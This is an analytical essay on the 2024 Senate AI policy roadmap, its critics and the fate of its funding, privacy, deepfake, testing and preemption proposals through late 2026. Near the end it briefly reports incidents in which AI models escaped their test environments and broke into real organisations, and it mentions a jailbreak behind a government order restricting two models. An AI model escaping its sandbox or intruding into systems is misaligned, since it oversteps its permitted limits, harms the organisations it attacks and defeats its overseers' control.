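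AI Now feared that the $32 billion a year would strengthen the largest technology companies, even though the senators presented it as a way to open up AI research. A few companies control much of the computing power that advanced AI requires. If the government gives universities money for computing, they may spend it renting machines from those companies, which can then use the revenue to extend their lead.

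Some of the senators' proposals might reduce this risk, such as funding the national laboratories, which run their own supercomputers. But the senators set no conditions on who could receive the money. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, correctly said that the senators never mentioned the concentration of power in the AI industry. She was wrong to say that they referred to regulation only to warn against it, since they invited committees to add requirements for high-risk uses.

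Free-market critics opposed the spending. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that private spending on AI could reach $200 billion by 2025, which makes public spending look unnecessary. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap* (2024), written for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, Londoño called the spending list industrial policy. He wanted Congress to let companies immediately deduct the full cost of research from their taxable income, so that companies rather than the government would choose the projects. He made an exception for better government data and software, which he thought could save taxpayers money.

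Young dismissed this view. In April 2024, before the roadmap came out, he told a Notre Dame audience that denying the returns on public research was a "quirky, libertarian impulse", The Observer reported. In July he told ChinaTalk that fundamental research is a public good of the kind that even the free-market economist Milton Friedman thought government should fund. Companies tend to spend too little on such research because their competitors can use the results. They mostly invest in things they can sell, so the $200 billion does not show that public funding is unnecessary.

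The public-good argument works for basic research but not for everything on the senators' list, which included building repairs and computer upgrades. Young conceded that members of Congress needed "more clarity" about what the money would buy. His reason for accepting NSCAI's figure was unlikely to reassure AI Now. He said "the best minds in the world" had told the group that it made sense, and the first two he named were Zuckerberg and Gates.

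### Extinction, "doomsday" and AGI

Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, said in its *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), "The roadmap has no destination." He complained that the Senate's leaders had not produced a draft law after a year of listening sessions. His group had already written one, the Responsible Advanced AI Act, which would create a government office with the authority to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

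Green-Lowe overstated his criticism when he said that the senators had not advocated any concrete legislation, because they had endorsed the CREATE AI Act and cited several other bills. But his criticism was fair on the risks he cared about, since none of those bills would force a developer to report or test a dangerous model.

Others with similar concerns were more welcoming. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had led a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, praised the senators for recognising the risks from AGI, but wanted regulation as soon as possible. Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, was impressed that they had covered both current harms and emerging threats, and supported more money for AI work at NIST. He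 too called for legislation. Green-Lowe and Tegmark seem to have disagreed more about how much credit the senators deserved for naming the problem than about what Congress should do.

Roll Call's article contrasts the roadmap with a 2023 statement in which 350 researchers and executives called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It reports that the roadmap "made no mention of extinction risks". The roadmap doesn't use the word "extinction", but the claim is misleading because the senators' introduction refers to "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" and their summary of the eighth forum mentions "catastrophic and existential risks". They also asked committees to work out how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be.

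Free-market readers disagreed about how the roadmap treated existential risk. Londoño was pleased that the senators had largely avoided arguments about it. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, thought several provisions catered to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", including the possible export controls and the classification of AI systems like nuclear secrets. Both had a point, because the senators wrote mostly about the benefits of AI but left room for severe restrictions.

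Green-Lowe's criticism applies to Young at least as much as to Schumer. Young had told a16z that many doomsday scenarios were "fantastical" but that "a couple" might be real. The roadmap's passage on AGI matches his preference for study before restriction. The Center for AI Policy, which thought a year of study was enough, saw the passage as another delay. Young was also not aiming for a single large law, and he did not expect the group's work to lead to sweeping legislation, according to the summary of Politico's podcast interview with him, *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill*.

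### Supporters and the senators' replies

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who attended the first forum, praised the roadmap and said the company would "help bring this roadmap to life". BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, welcomed the roadmap's emphasis on innovation, its risk-based approach and its call for a federal privacy law (BSA 2024).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that many of the roadmap's more than 80 recommendations matched its own. Richards (2024), writing for the Chamber, listed the shared computing resource for researchers, the search for gaps in existing law, money for the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, and easier immigration for skilled workers. His two reservations were that the senators had no cohesive international strategy and had not explained how the government would get the expertise it needed. Young had also wanted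 the government to have more of that expertise.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* supports a privacy law, better government data and funding for NIST. It also asks Congress to keep AI money separate from general IT spending, which the senators had listed together. AI Now had condemned the long process, but the center praised the breadth of the consultation as a safeguard against "knee-jerk" policies.

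Venkatasubramanian thought it telling that the groups celebrating the roadmap had been "implacably opposed" to governing AI. But some supporters, including Tegmark and Gastfriend, wanted new laws, and even BSA wanted a new privacy law.

Schumer called the roadmap "balanced" and repeated that the working group meant to supplement the committees. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society complained that the senators set a figure for spending but asked committees only to "consider" or "explore" many of the rules. Schumer's reply is a reasonable answer to people who expected a finished bill, but it does not explain that difference. Six months later, experts quoted in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) still expected any resulting laws to favour industry and play down civil rights.

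In the roadmap, the senators asked committees to evaluate whether best practices were needed on how much to automate. Heinrich went further in his launch statement, saying the roadmap laid out guardrails that included "preventing the automation of tasks that only should be done by humans".

Young does not seem to have answered the civil rights groups directly. He came closest in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said the main challenge was to adapt existing laws on privacy and consumer protection, through the courts or legislation when necessary. He was proud that "two conservative Republicans and two liberal Democrats" had agreed on so much. Overton had already said that if bipartisanship required such tepid language on bias, it was like a reunion of Civil War veterans at which nobody could mention segregation.

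## What became of the roadmap's proposals and Young's positions

Young did not expect Congress to pass one sweeping AI law. Late in 2023, he told the Indianapolis television station WISH-TV that committees would begin debating AI bills in the first three months of 2024, but he would not guess how many they would consider.

Young correctly predicted that Congress would not pass a sweeping AI law. There was still no comprehensive federal law in early 2026, as MeriTalk noted. His timetable for the committees was slightly optimistic. The Senate Rules Committee approved its three election bills in May 2024, but the Commerce Committee did not vote on Young's bills until 31 July.

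The Commerce Committee approved six measures that Young counted among his priorities, according to a list carried by Giant FM, an Indiana radio broadcaster. They included the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act, the public awareness campaign and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses intimate deepfakes. The fifth aimed to increase American participation in setting technical standards. The sixth, which the committee added to the Future of AI Innovation Act, would create a non-profit foundation to raise private money for NIST's work.

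Supporters hoped to attach the Future of AI Innovation Act to the defence policy bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that this failed after a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, pushed back. The AI bill died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Republicans had by then won the Senate, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, so Young's bill now has to get past a chairman who helped stop it in 2024.

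### Money and the research resource

Congress did not pass the emergency AI funding that the working group wanted. In March 2025 it funded most agencies for the rest of the fiscal year at roughly the 2024 level. Non-defence AI research had received less than a tenth of the $32 billion target in fiscal 2024. Fiscal 2026, the year NSCAI had planned to reach the target, ended in September 2026 without a comparable increase.

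Young's older cause, the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, did no better. For fiscal 2024, the Act authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. For fiscal 2026, the Act authorized about $17.8 billion, and Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion. The gap that Young wanted to close grew from about $6.5 billion to about $9 billion.

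Young was still arguing for research at a CSIS event with Cantwell in January 2026. He said public investment would "de-risk" new technologies so that companies could step in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026).

No law yet authorizes the National AI Research Resource. Young, Heinrich, Rounds and the Democrat Cory Booker reintroduced the CREATE AI Act on 29 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). The announcement gives no budget for the resource.

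The bill's supporters want it for different reasons. Rounds said it would help carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wanted independent scientists to be able to test advanced models and study how to prevent people from losing control of them. Despite this support, the bill has not passed in either Congress.

### Privacy and intimate deepfakes

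A federal privacy law, the proposal the senators had been firmest about, also failed. Cantwell and the House Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers had published a draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. Unlike the roadmap, the draft dealt with the two hardest questions by proposing to override many state privacy laws and allow individuals to sue. A House committee cancelled its vote on the bill that June. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

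The roadmap's clearest success is on intimate deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz wrote with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, became law on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Act fits Young's views well, because it targets a particular harm and covers real photographs as well as AI-generated ones. The roadmap's contribution is less clear, because the senators had supported only "consideration" of legislation on the subject and neither of the Act's main authors belonged to the working group.

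### The testing institute and testing before release

The AI Safety Institute survived, but without the legal basis Young and Cantwell wanted to give it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 to reflect the administration's move away from AI safety. Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). By mid-October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

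The center continued its testing work under the new name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for back doors, helps industry write voluntary standards, and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. But no law establishes the center, so an administration can change its mission as well as its name.

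Congress has not enacted a framework for testing models before release. President Biden's executive order required developers to report on very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government can review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch (Fortune, 2026), but participation is voluntary. The administration later said it had agreed on a safety testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It had not published the agreement by mid-October, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

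The government also showed that it could act without a framework. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

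In 2024 the senators had asked committees to work out "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems. The department decided this for one company under a power it already had. The order complicates Young's argument that existing law covers most of what is needed. Existing law let the government act quickly, but a developer could not have predicted the order, and Young had promised developers "regulatory certainty". Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, complained before an August meeting that companies needed clear rules, "not constantly changing dictates from the White House".

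In September 2026 some senators discussed firmer rules under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

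In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) named Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as the people discussing the proposal, and reported that Cantwell had also weighed in. None of the four senators who wrote the roadmap was on that list. The talks went well beyond the roadmap, which had left open whether testing should be compulsory. However, Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. By the end of the month, Congress seemed unlikely to act on the gravest risks before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

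### Young's bills since the roadmap

Young instead introduced a series of narrower bills. None of the six described here would require a company to test a model or delay its release.

Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. The main change was political. The bill would now authorize CAISI in place of the AI Safety Institute and reflects the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). Much of the rest resembles the 2024 version, including voluntary standards, places to test systems with the national laboratories, prize competitions, public datasets and a coalition with allies. CAISI changed its name again within eight months, so the senators will have to update the bill.

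The reintroduced CREATE AI Act would support research. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act deals with theft and sabotage by foreign governments. Young introduced it with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who sits with him on the Intelligence Committee. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a "playbook" covering weaknesses in advanced AI systems, security strategies, and contingency plans, according to *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Young's office. *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Kelly's office, describes the result as "security guidance". The playbook could help companies that want to protect their models, but guidance does little to change the behavior of companies unwilling to spend money on security.

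On 12 March 2026, Young and the Democrat Ben Ray Luján introduced the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, which came out of Young's work as chairman of the biotechnology commission. Laboratories often record biological data in incompatible ways, so researchers must clean it up before training a model on it. Under the bill, NIST would set common standards for federally funded datasets, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American Leadership in AI and Biotech* (Office of Senator Young, 2026).

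This could speed up the medical advances that Young often talks about. It could also make it easier to train models with dangerous biological abilities, the risk that worried him most in 2023. How much it adds to that risk depends on which data the standards cover and who can access the data, and the announcement does not describe any limits on access.

The AI DATA Act, which Young introduced on 10 June 2026 with Kelly and fellow Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have the federal government track AI's effect on jobs more closely. It would update three federal labour surveys, which cover job openings and layoffs, how people spend their time, and workers' careers over many years. The Census Bureau would also ask businesses about AI every quarter for ten years, and two departments would publish an annual report, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill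 to Track, Inform AI’s Impact* (2026).

Young had predicted in 2023 that labour would divide the parties. Senators who disagree about protecting workers can still agree to collect better data on them, which would help settle whether AI is displacing people. But the bill would not retrain or compensate anyone who lost a job in the meantime.

The AI for Mainstreet Act is the most modest of the six. Young and Cantwell introduced it on 7 January 2026 to have the government's existing small business centres teach owners how to use AI and protect their data, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Young, Cantwell Introduce Bill to Help Small Businesses Succeed in Digital Economy* (2026).

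### State AI laws

A year after the roadmap came out, Cruz tried to use the Republican tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate version would only have kept states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, so Young voted to remove it. His vote is weak evidence of what he thought, because Cruz voted the same way. Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, said Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

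Young supports pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, with some exceptions. At the CSIS event in January 2026, he favoured a federal standard but said that "as a practical matter" Congress might have to accommodate "narrow areas of state concern", such as deepfake laws. His argument was about investment. Companies decide whether to build something by comparing the expected return with a minimum they require, the "hurdle rate", and he said they could not make that comparison if they lost faith in the regulatory system.

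This leaves the question of what the federal standard would contain. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that Young's own bill could supply it. He suggests that CAISI would help federal agencies develop best practices until they occupied the whole field of AI regulation, which would displace state laws by implication.

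Jung's claim seems doubtful. Courts generally infer this kind of pre-emption when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room, but the practices in Young's bill are voluntary. It would also be strange for a state's binding requirement to give way to federal advice that a company could ignore.

Jay Obernolte, the House Republican whom Young had found encouraging in 2024, released a draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026. It would override, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Young's exception for deepfake laws would fit within the draft because those laws concern use, though his remarks in January were less detailed.

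### The letters of autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026, Young wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asking for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts to better understand the threats that AI poses to national security. He warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Rubio had also taken on the role of national security adviser in 2025, which probably explains why Young sent him a request about the council.

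Neither Rubio nor the council appears to have answered publicly. Trump met AI executives at the White House five days later, and on 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This resembles what Young wanted, but it is broader than talks with the National Security Council, and nothing connects the announcement to his letter.

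Rounds asked for considerably more in an October letter that he and Cantwell sent to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, after a series of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into real organisations. The senators wanted CAISSI to lead work on measurable safety standards, including for the sites where companies train and test their models. They also wanted the government to test models for dangerous abilities at CAISSI and the national laboratories, with universities and other qualified outsiders allowed to take part.

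Outside testers currently depend on the companies. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated one hacking incident at OpenAI's invitation, and that non-disclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss. A government testing site could reduce this dependence if companies chose or were required to hand over their models.

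Rounds and Cantwell followed up on 17 November with a letter about cyberattacks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). They wrote that AI had uncovered old flaws in PHP, software behind millions of websites, and that some banks could not tell whether an AI agent in a customer's account was working for the customer. They asked NIST for standards on what AI agents may access and how organisations should monitor them, with audits to check security. They also proposed a national competition to shorten the time between finding a serious flaw and protecting people from it. The senators wrote that the task force's plan should give agencies specific responsibilities and measurable milestones.

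Johnson describes the October letter as a call for new regulations as well as standards. In the November letter, Rounds and Cantwell did not say whether companies would have to follow the standards or what would happen if they failed an audit, and NIST does not normally enforce the standards it writes. But the senators asked the task force to specify any further "authorities" it needed, which leaves room for binding rules later.

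Of the working group's other two members, Schumer pressed the Department of Homeland Security for an updated plan to help state and local governments deal with AI cyber threats, according to MeriTalk. Heinrich said, when he reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, that Congress had a responsibility to "rein in" AI's potential harms, though that bill mostly expands access to AI.

Young's letter was the more cautious of the Republican requests, since the government could grant it by holding meetings. His Future of AI Innovation Act would go further by establishing the testing body in law, and he has supported binding rules against intimate deepfakes. On advanced models, though, he is still asking for information and preparation. In 2023 he said he wanted regulation because of the danger of AI-assisted pathogens, but his bill would still let a developer decline a biological test.
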